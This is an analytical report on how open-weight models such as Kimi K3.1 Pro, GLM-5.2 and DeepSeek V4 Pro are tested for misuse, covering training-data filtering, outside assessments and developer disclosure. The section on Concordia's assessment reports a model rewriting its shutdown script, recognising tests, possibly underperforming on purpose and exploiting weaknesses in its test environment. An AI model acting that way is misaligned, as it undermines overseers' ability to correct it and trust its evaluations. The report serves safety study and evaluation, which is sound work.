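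In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning even harder. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered it out of the data for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Between the normal training steps, they added steps of gradient ascent, which adjust the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model at predicting unseen medical text, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

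If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, a $20 attack would cost $400, which would hardly stop anyone. Needing 20 times as much text could be a much bigger obstacle, at least in subjects where little text exists.

### The filter on gpt-oss

OpenAI reused filters built for GPT-4o to catch material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the training data of gpt-oss, according to the model card. Yet the filtering had no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

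The tests may explain the contrast with *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI's biology tests mostly use harmless stand-ins, and a filter aimed at weapons would leave in the biology those tests cover. The filter could therefore have removed something important without changing the scores. It could also have been too narrow to matter. Casper and colleagues point out that the results of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it, and that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. Scores for an unfiltered build of gpt-oss would help settle the question, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any.

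### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without hacking data

Before introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training expanded, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The company traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage that follows pretraining, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. Because it aimed not to extend the frontier of cyber capability, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages before releasing the weights and kept the general programming tasks.

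Moonshot then ran an unpublished in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, giving the model three attempts at each task. The scores below for all four models come from Constantin. The last column is an inference from those scores.

| Model | Tasks solved | Gain over Kimi K3 | Solved if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | – | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 47.7 points | 17 |
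| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 52.4 points | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 57.2 points | 19 |

The share of the improvement that filtering removed is:

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 17%

After filtering, the model kept about five-sixths of its gain over Kimi K3. The filter looks more effective when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the model is still very capable, since it can exploit about four out of five flaws.

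Even the 17% is uncertain. Neither Maier nor Constantin gives the number of tasks, but all four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21. The test could also have had a larger multiple of 21 tasks, but 21 is the simplest explanation. If there were 21, the filter lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily happen by chance, and the released model trails DeepSeek's by one. The improvement from 7 tasks to 17 is much too large to dismiss as chance.

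That improvement matters more, because it happened even though Moonshot had removed the security material. The most likely explanation is that general programming skill carries over to hacking. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves, run experiments and recover when one fails, and ordinary programming tasks teach all of this. When gpt-oss failed at hacking exercises, it was mostly because it handled time and tools badly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro had far more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, across hundreds of subjects. This training probably corrected many such failings.

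The filter may also have missed a lot, since a routine bug report can explain a flaw without mentioning security. Without knowing what Moonshot removed, outsiders can't tell how much of the model's hacking ability comes from material the filter missed and how much comes from general skill. In either case, a developer who wants a strong programming model to be bad at hacking will need to do more than delete the obvious hacking material, and may have to accept a model that is weaker at programming.

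Moonshot's method also differs from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The company describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with more training, and the removal that Maier describes covers only the later stages. K3.1 Pro would therefore have kept whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining, so the evidence that models resist retraining on subjects they have never seen doesn't apply to it.

Moonshot does not appear to have reported whether retraining restores the lost points. It might, because a computer can check whether an exploit works, so an attacker could have the model practise through reinforcement learning without first collecting a large library of hacking texts. Biology is harder to practise this way because checking an answer may require a laboratory. The main obstacle to retraining K3.1 Pro is its size, since 2.8 trillion parameters would be too many for most individuals to retrain. But the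 model already solves 81% of the tasks, so they have little need to retrain it.

Accounts of the launch also don't mention how much data Moonshot removed, how it identified that data, or how the filtered and unfiltered builds compare on ordinary programming. The company had promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were available. Moonshot does not appear to have published a technical report since. Outsiders can now test the model themselves, as American and British government testers did with its predecessor for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

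### When the model can look things up

Filtering the training data can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights, but the information is still available on the internet. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a search tool retrieved it.

No newer published study seems to have given a filtered model a browser and measured how much of the missing ability returns. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss hint that some of it could, since browsing raised the model's score on tacit knowledge in biology. The problem probably grows as models improve, because a better model can interpret a technical paper on a subject missing from its training data.

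Filtering should still help against an attacker who doesn't know what to look for. A model that has learned a subject can point out a missing step or a mistaken assumption unprompted, but one that depends on documents can do this only if someone, or its own search, finds the right ones. Information that is scattered, badly indexed or absent from the web is also harder to supply. To measure this remaining protection, a developer would have to test the filtered model both without documents and with a browser and a collection of relevant papers.

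### What filtering costs

Filtering takes the same knowledge away from defenders as from attackers. Moonshot itself argued that open-weight models help security teams, for example by checking old software that is rarely reviewed, but those teams now have the filtered version too. A company that hosts its model can give trusted customers fuller access. A publisher of filtered weights could do something similar by hosting an unfiltered version itself, but it would have to pay for at least part of the training twice.

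*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* proposes a way to avoid this in mixture-of-experts models, such as Kimi K3, which divide much of their network into parts called experts and use only some of them for each token. The method moves hazardous knowledge into particular experts, which the developer can remove before delivering the model. In the experiment where unlearning mostly wore off, this method kept most of its effect because the researchers did the ordinary training on the full model and removed those experts afterward. That result concerns training by the developer, and an attacker who retrains the delivered model might recover more of the knowledge.

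A developer also has to decide what counts as hazardous. A course on secure programming has to explain how programs fail, and the virology behind a vaccine overlaps with the virology behind a weapon. Broad filters therefore damage legitimate work, but narrowing them lets some hazardous material through. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents may reduce the damage, because the developer can keep the harmless parts of a mixed text. Casper and colleagues list two questions that better filtering won't answer. The first is whether a model can develop unsafe abilities from data that a filter correctly approved, and the second is whether removing one subject harms performance in another. The Kimi scores suggest that the answer to the first question is yes for hacking.

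Measured losses in general performance have been small so far. *Deep Ignorance* found no decline in unrelated abilities. Glarou and Jaggi found that stronger suppression made their models worse at predicting the text they were supposed to learn, although the trade-off improved in larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, less than a point behind the hosted Claude Opus 5.5. The filtered model is clearly good at programming, but only a score for the unfiltered build on the same test would show whether filtering made it worse.

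## Outside testing and when it happens

Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability with a test it has not published, so other people have to trust the scores. Independent testers can check such claims, and they have no launch date to meet. Their findings can change more if they test before the weights are public, because the developer can still respond to a bad result by delaying the release, removing some of the model's knowledge, publishing a smaller model or cancelling. After release, the same result can only be used to warn users, help defenders prepare and influence the next model.

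Outside testers tend to get better access just as they lose their influence over the release. Before the weights are published, they can test only what the developer lets them reach. Afterward, they can run the model on their own machines and retrain it without asking anyone.

### Tencent's Hy4: outside firms before the release

*DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese technology company Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before release. Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on 4 November and promised to publish the weights and system cards (similar to model cards) in the following days. The firms' findings could therefore have changed the release. It is unclear whether they did, what the firms tested, or how deeply they tested it.

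Tencent said it had limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to defensive content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). As with Moonshot's filter, outside testers would need to compare Hy4 with a version trained on the full data to check this claim convincingly, and only Tencent could supply that version.

The testing also came later than it first appears, because Tencent (2026) had already published a preview of Hy4 with 770 billion parameters on 28 August. If the firms had found something alarming in the final version, Tencent could have held back whatever that version added, but not the preview. METR and the other reviewers of gpt-oss were involved earlier, while OpenAI could still change its experiments.

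### Kimi K3: results four days before the planned release

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, calls the assessment preliminary. The two bodies ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

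One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is given a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. At the last stage, the model can run any code on the target.

The institutes also tested models on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to work out the attack on its own. Each model got several attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

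The exact ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI, open-weight) | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to the last stage | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

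Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its 10 attempts. In earlier tests, the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven. Kimi K3's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker needs only one success. If the true rate were 10% and attempts were independent, 20 attempts would give an attacker about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

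That calculation suits the simulation better than a real network. The Last Ones has no defenders, doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and contains a route that its designers deliberately included. NIST concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once somebody directs it and gives it access. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study a year earlier, no model could finish even an easy range without help. The two studies used different ranges, so their results don't measure progress exactly, but it's clear enough that models have become better at these attacks.

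Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the network. This is worrying in a hosted service, but it makes the scores easier to interpret, because K3 tried the tasks and often failed rather than refusing them.

The institutes switched off the American models' server-side guardrails to measure the models' full ability. Attackers can use only the guarded services, so the practical gap between those services and K3's weights is probably smaller than the gap in the scores.

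The assessment had no visible effect on the release. Moonshot published the weights under its own licence, which allows people to modify the model and places its main conditions on larger businesses, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes published their findings without recommending for or against the release. Four days before the planned release, Moonshot could realistically have postponed or cancelled it, but could hardly have filtered the training data and retrained the model.

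Whether the results gave Moonshot a reason to stop the release depends on the rule applied. On both tests, K3 was far behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking. Publishing K3 raised the level of hacking ability anyone could download. It was October before Moonshot announced its aim of not extending the cyber frontier. K3 would have failed the strict reading of that aim, which counts only downloadable models.

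### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking: results within weeks of release

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, 31 days after the weights came out. Z.AI had reported no results of its own for hacking or safeguards, so the assessment gave users information that the developer hadn't.

CAISI no longer depended on the developer for access. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran them on rented servers under their own control. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure they had set the model up properly. They could test the model in the form a downloader would get, without server-side guardrails.

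The safeguard results varied a lot with how testers asked. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve similar skills but no stated malice. A developer that reported only the first result would make the model look much safer than one that reported only the second. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones.

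CAISI tested every model with its refusal training in place, and it acknowledges that people can remove the refusals from open weights. It therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound, since they cover only what someone could obtain by prompting. CAISI had the weights on its own servers, so it had the access needed to remove the refusals and test the models without them.

The assessment also places GLM-5.2 in time. CAISI estimates each model's ability from its results on many tasks, using a method that psychologists developed for exams:

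chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. On the scale CAISI uses in its charts, a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by 10. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI can then look for an earlier American model of similar ability. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

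A single score for a model's ability does not show all the uncertainty. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% (±0.9 points) on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment, but 24.4% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later. The settings may have differed. The three-point difference is small compared with the gap to the American models, but it is more than a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is even less certain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

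The British institute's own tests gave a similar result. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and an earlier DeepSeek V4 Pro trail the leading closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Better software around the model might help with the second problem.

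A released model cannot be recalled, but these figures are still useful to people who defend networks. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, since defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. Price also matters. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At $1.19 per attempt, an attacker can afford many failures, although DeepSeek's model also made less progress.

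Results for an earlier Kimi model show why outside testers should use more than one test. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation 36 days later. The model scored higher than gpt-oss on one hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench (50.5% against 42.2%), but lower on another, Cybench (40.0% against 49.5%). A rule based on whether a new model beats the best existing open weights would give opposite results on the two benchmarks. CAISI's published results also cover general abilities and political censorship, but not how the model responds to harmful requests.

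### DeepSeek V4 Pro: a commissioned assessment 15 weeks later

DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August 2026 and paid Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, to assess it. The results came out in late November, about 15 weeks after the model. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes an 84-page report with 36 evaluations. Of these, 16 tested what the model could do, 13 tested how it tended to behave, and 7 tested how well it withstood attempts to get around its safeguards.

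According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. Under the contract, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia could publish what it liked, but it tested the model through an API and saw only what the model returned. METR had needed OpenAI's approval to publish its gpt-oss review, though it saw unpublished details of the training data.

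Payment terms don't remove every possible conflict of interest. Concordia wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, whose GLM 5.3 is in the comparison, and helped write the framework that the red lines in DeepSeek's December policy are based on. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field and aren't evidence that Concordia favoured anyone, but they are a reason to want a second tester with different connections.

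Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's hosted GPT 5.6 Sol. Its main findings in the five areas were:

| Area | Finding for V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help people find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests and may lower knowledge barriers, including in laboratory troubleshooting |
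| Chemistry | Knows a good deal, but less than the strongest models in the comparison |
| Harmful manipulation | Manipulates less skilfully than the April version; avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but less often than other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long |

In all five areas, DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous abilities than both the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. This supports DeepSeek's decision to publish, at least in terms of marginal risk, because attackers already had access to more capable weights. Concordia checked its records of the ability tests for refusals, which could have lowered the scores and weakened this evidence.

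When testers adapted their attacks to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The results without guardrails are the ones that apply to misuse of the downloaded weights.

In one set of loss-of-control tests, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. These percentages are hard to interpret because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, including in 80% of the shutdown runs without guardrails (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*). A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse outside it, and the results don't show which. This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, since recognising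 a test doesn't help a model answer a hard chemistry question, though the model could do worse on purpose.

Concordia AI also saw the model look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, though few of these shortcuts worked exactly. It checked for questions the model might have seen in training as well. Such checks are useful in any misuse test because a model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is.

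DeepSeek's weights had been public since August, so Concordia could have downloaded and retrained them. Concordia's summary describes only testing through the API, which would not normally allow retraining, and mentions no retrained version. It is unclear whether the full report includes a test of one.

Late test results can still shape the next model. CAISI tested the April version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the month it came out and estimated that its general abilities were about eight months behind the frontier. The American research group FAR.AI found that version's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas, as Stan notes. Concordia found the August version substantially safer. DeepSeek may have responded to the outside criticism, or it may have been working on safety anyway.

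### What a developer can test and outsiders have not

None of these outside assessments is known to include a model retrained for misuse.

| Model | Outside testers | When results appeared | Access | Test of a retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hy4 | Alice, Fangcun AI | Unclear; testing took place before release | Unclear | Unclear |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI, CAISI | Four days before the planned weight release | Hosted model | None described |
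| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 31 days after the weights | Downloaded weights | None; refusal training left in place |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 36 days after release | Unclear | None described |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Concordia AI | About 15 weeks after release | API | Unclear; none in the summary |

An outside tester who has the weights can buy computing power and use public training software. But the tester lacks much of what OpenAI had when it retrained gpt-oss, including a pre-release version of the model, training data from OpenAI's own experts, and knowledge of what OpenAI's filters had removed.

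The size of the newest models adds to the cost. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 20 Nvidia H200 processors. Ordinary retraining needs several times more, though methods that adjust only a small part of the model need less. A government institute could probably pay for this. A small non-profit might not manage it, and couldn't have in the week between Kimi K3's launch and the published results.

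Kimi K3 also illustrates how much a test without retraining can leave unknown. The Decoder suggests that its hacking scores lagged behind its general ability because of the way Moonshot trained it. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on such outputs would learn a lot about programming and much less about attacks. The accusation is unproven, but if the explanation is right, K3 scored low because it lacked practice that an attacker's retraining would supply.

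Moonshot's next step fits that explanation. It trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, which scored more than twice as high on the company's own exploit test. That test was not ExploitBench, and few attackers could match the amount of training involved. Still, Moonshot started from the model that UK AISI and CAISI had assessed in July, and their results gave little indication that further training could improve it so much. Extra hacking practice had barely improved gpt-oss. Outsiders can't tell whether more training will greatly improve a model's hacking until somebody retrains it.

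Even without training tools, government testers can measure things that a developer can't. UK AISI and CAISI had access to American models with the server-side guardrails off, so they could compare Kimi K3 with the full capabilities of the closed frontier. Moonshot, as an ordinary customer, would see only the guarded versions and could easily underestimate them. If a developer's release rule refers to the closed frontier, the outside comparison may be better than its own. UK AISI and CAISI also keep some of their tests private, so the questions are less likely to be in a model's training data.

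A staged launch leaves time for both kinds of testing. Moonshot planned to release the weights 11 days after the hosted launch for Kimi K3, and 11 days after the announcement for K3.1 Pro. Eleven days is enough time to run existing benchmarks but not to design a retraining study. If Moonshot gave outside testers the weights privately a few months before publication, the testers could retrain the model while Moonshot could still withhold it. They would have to protect the weights against theft as carefully as Moonshot does, because a leak would have the same effect as a release.

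## What DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi releases document, and how to read the gaps

Much of what the public knows about how Chinese open-weight models could be misused comes from outside testers, because the developers' own documents mainly describe how well the models perform. When those documents cover misuse, they tend to report how a model responds to harmful requests, not what it could do after retraining.

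### DeepSeek, from R1 to V4

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 is about reasoning rather than misuse, but it includes a result that matters for reading safety scores. R1 did worse than the older V3 on a test of factual knowledge in Chinese, which DeepSeek attributed to safety training that had taught R1 to decline some of the questions. DeepSeek wrote that R1 could have scored above 70% without that training. Refusals can therefore make a model look less knowledgeable than it is, even on a test unrelated to weapons.

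In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, with safety material DeepSeek had added. DeepSeek tested R1's responses to harmful requests with and without the risk-control system around its hosted service. It rated the model's safety as moderate without the system, about the same as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with it. The moderate rating applies to the downloaded weights, since they don't include the system.

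DeepSeek also warned in *Nature* that R1's reasoning could make dangerous answers more practical and that further fine-tuning could undo its protections. OpenAI had described the same danger the month before, in its malicious fine-tuning study of gpt-oss. But DeepSeek is not known to have published a test of how much a retrained R1 could do.

NIST reports that in 2025 the US government's CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528 and the later V3.1 with gpt-oss and three hosted American models on 19 benchmarks. Some were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. NIST described the DeepSeek models' security shortcomings as a possible risk to developers, consumers and national security.

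DeepSeek published a long technical report and a short model card for V4, whose preview came out on 24 April 2026. The report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with five other models on 22 tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and tool use. Its evaluation chapters contain no test of weapons knowledge, hacking or refusals.

DeepSeek explains smaller gaps in the same evaluation chapters. Some results for two rival Chinese models are missing, and DeepSeek says the rivals' services were too busy to answer its queries. The chapters have no such note about misuse tests, so readers can't tell whether DeepSeek skipped them or ran them and didn't publish the results.

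A lack of equipment probably doesn't explain the omission. DeepSeek describes a platform that can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (isolated environments where a model can execute code) at once, and hacking exercises need much the same setup. The company also made time for less urgent evaluations. It had people compare V4 Pro's work on 30 Chinese office tasks with Claude Opus 4.6's, without knowing which model had produced which. It also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether they would make V4 Pro their main programming model, and 52% said yes.

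DeepSeek's eight-page model card (2026) covers the models' design, distribution, licence, intended uses and training data. It reports no misuse tests of either the released model or a retrained version. In the data section, DeepSeek explains how it tries to keep personal information out of training but does not mention filtering material on weapons or hacking. Under acceptable use, the card refers API customers to DeepSeek's terms of service. For people who download the weights, it gives only the MIT License, a standard free-software licence that does not forbid any particular use.

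DeepSeek released an updated model, V4 Pro 0813, in August. NVIDIA (2026), which offers the model on its own platform, still lists the V4 technical report as a reference for it, but that report describes the preview. Concordia AI found that the August version is safer than the preview and less skilled at covert manipulation. Test results for one version of a model are therefore only a rough guide to the next.

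### Qwen and Kimi

Alibaba's record is the hardest of the six to establish. Alibaba announced that it had removed training data from Qwen4-Max to limit the model's use in cyberattacks, but that model is closed. For its open-weight releases, including Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen4-35B-A3B in December 2026, it is unclear whether Alibaba tested the models for weapons knowledge or hacking ability, or retrained a copy of them as an attacker would. It has published open-weight filters called Qwen3Guard. Like Meta's Llama Guard, these are optional.

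OpenAI has published some of the missing scores for Qwen3 Thinking, and Meta has published some for Qwen3.6 27B. Neither company had much reason to draw out everything a rival's model could do, so the Qwen scores are best read as minimums.

Moonshot has published more, including a round of automated red teaming in its July 2025 paper on Kimi K2. A program called Promptfoo generated hostile prompts and disguised some of them. Moonshot compared K2 with DeepSeek and Qwen models on requests involving subjects such as crime, privacy and security. Like Meta's red teaming of Llama 4, this measures whether the model complies with harmful requests, not how much dangerous knowledge it has.

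Moonshot also published both the finished K2 model and its base model. A base model has been through pretraining but not the later training that turns it into an assistant, which is when developers usually teach refusals. A good refusal rate for the finished K2 therefore shows little about the base model. An attacker who starts from the base model may have few refusals to remove, but would need to do more work to make it follow instructions well.

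It is unclear whether Moonshot repeated the red teaming for K2.5 or K3, or tested either model for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. The clearest public evidence about K3 comes from the joint British and American hacking assessment and the biology scores that Meta published.

For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot did report a hacking test, the in-house exploit test it used to compare the filtered and unfiltered builds. Moonshot reports that scores on this test rose from 33.3% for K3 to 81% for K3.1 Pro, while scores on its own benchmark for long programming tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. A separate hacking test is useful because a reader who had seen only the programming scores would have expected a modest change. Better programming may still explain much of the jump in hacking, since one benchmark captures only part of what a model learned.

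This is also a reason for caution about DeepSeek's V4 report. Its strong programming results are a poor substitute for a hacking test. They include 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults.

### Why a missing document does not prove a missing test

In 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for "frontier risks", the severe dangers that come with the most advanced AI. According to Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and could not get a comment from the company, and the scope and timing of the evaluation are unknown. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news, reported that the tests covered self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It cited one person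 familiar with the matter and did not say which models were tested or what the tests found.

The evidence for this is thin, but the claim is plausible. A company can run a test for its own engineers, a regulator or a cautious executive without intending to publish the results. China also has a pre-deployment filing system for AI models, which could hold other documents that the public never sees. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025), which covers an assessment of that system by researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba, describes it as growing quickly but opaque to developers. The article also warns that exemptions for open-source AI could be risky if nobody monitors them. However, the views of individual researchers are not a company's account of its own tests, and neither Alibaba nor Moonshot appears to have described unpublished frontier-risk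 tests.

How much silence reveals depends on how often companies that test also publish. Suppose a share *t* of developers run a certain test, a share *p* of those publish something about it, and the ones that don't test publish nothing. The chance that a silent developer ran the test is then:

P(tested, given silence) = *t*(1 − *p*) / (*t*(1 − *p*) + 1 − *t*)

In a hypothetical case where half of all developers run the test and only 10% of those publish the results, a developer that publishes nothing still has a 47% chance of having run it, so its silence is very weak evidence that it didn't. If 60% publish, the chance falls to 29%. If 95% publish, it falls to about 5%, and silence becomes strong evidence that the developer didn't run the test.

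Before December 2026, DeepSeek was much closer to the first case. Whether or not the newspaper's sources were right, DeepSeek had published little about severe risks, so the missing section in the V4 report is weak evidence about what its staff did. The same omission would be more suspicious from a company that normally publishes hacking and weapons scores. Google had described tests of weapons knowledge for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which is one reason to take its silence on the subject for Gemma 4 more seriously.

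### Why an unpublished test earns no credit

Even someone who is fairly sure that DeepSeek tested its models in 2025 can't conclude much from that. The test may have covered a model that is no longer in use, left the model's refusals in place, or found a serious danger. If two developers of detective-novel models each retrained a copy and kept the results private, one might have recovered 5 endings and the other 95, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

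Giving credit for unpublished results would also discourage companies from publishing. A company could earn credit just by making a remark to a reporter, with no risk that anyone would find a mistake in its work. A competitor that published its scores would get no more credit and would open its methods to criticism, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The same standard has to apply to the biology thresholds that OpenAI told METR about but did not share.

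Developers have good reasons to keep test questions private. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test, and some could help an attacker. These reasons apply much less to the date of the test, the version of the model, the domains tested and whether the testers had removed the model's refusals. Whether to publish scores is harder to decide, because a very high score could advertise a model to criminals, though a developer that got such a score should probably not publish the weights.

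An independent reviewer who sees unpublished material can narrow the gap, as METR did for gpt-oss. If such a reviewer confirmed that it had read DeepSeek's 2025 results, and stated which model version was tested and how thoroughly, outsiders could reasonably give DeepSeek partial credit without seeing the scores, because someone other than the developer would have checked that the evidence existed.

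### The six developers compared

In the table below, "not documented" means that the developer's documents discussed here report no such test, although the developer may have run one. "Unclear" means that the available evidence is inconclusive. No entry reads "not done", because confirming that normally requires the developer to say it didn't run the test. Meta did so for Code World Model when it explained why it had not tested malicious fine-tuning.

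| Model and release of weights | Deepest test documented | Domains | Scores published | Comparison models | Outside review | Timing of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b, 5 August 2025 | Malicious fine-tuning | Biology, cyberattacks | Yes | o3, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | METR, SecureBio, Daniel Kang | Before release |
| Meta Muse Glimmer, 10 August 2026 | Without guardrails (inferred) | Chemistry and biology; other ratings inferred from Muse Spark | Yes | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B, Kimi K3 | Unclear | In the model card |
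| Meta Muse Spark Open, 15 October 2026 | Unclear | Those in Meta's framework | Unclear; full report promised | Unclear | Unclear | Full report due after release |
| Google Gemma 4, 2026 | Without guardrails | Harmful content; weapons and hacking not documented | No | Earlier Gemma models | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek V4 preview, 24 April 2026 | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | CAISI, FAR.AI | After release |
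| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, 13 August 2026 | Without guardrails, by an outside tester | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation, loss of control | Yes | April V4 Pro, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, GPT 5.6 Sol | Concordia AI | About 15 weeks after release |
| Alibaba Qwen4-35B-A3B, December 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Moonshot Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hosted model, by outside testers; Moonshot's own tests unclear | Cyberattacks | Yes | GLM-5.2, leading US models | UK AISI, CAISI | Four days before the planned release |
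| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro, due by 4 November 2026 | Exploit test; guardrails unclear | Cyberattacks | Yes | Kimi K3, unfiltered build, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Unclear | At the announcement, 11 days before the weights were due |

A fuller row means there is better evidence about a model, not that the model is safer. The row for V4 Pro 0813 covers more domains than the one for gpt-oss, but the test was shallower and its results came more than three months after people began downloading the weights. The two DeepSeek rows differ a great deal because of one commissioned assessment, although the models are less than four months apart. A judgment of DeepSeek based on "V4" without a date would therefore be either too harsh or too generous.

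An independent index provides a limited check on this way of scoring. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models rates developers on many separate points of disclosure, and it assessed DeepSeek in December 2025. Its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company zero for naming its largest public datasets and for identifying its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training. The assessors found an older DeepSeek document about data the company had collected itself while respecting websites' rules for crawlers, but they gave no point because the document did not name the crawler.

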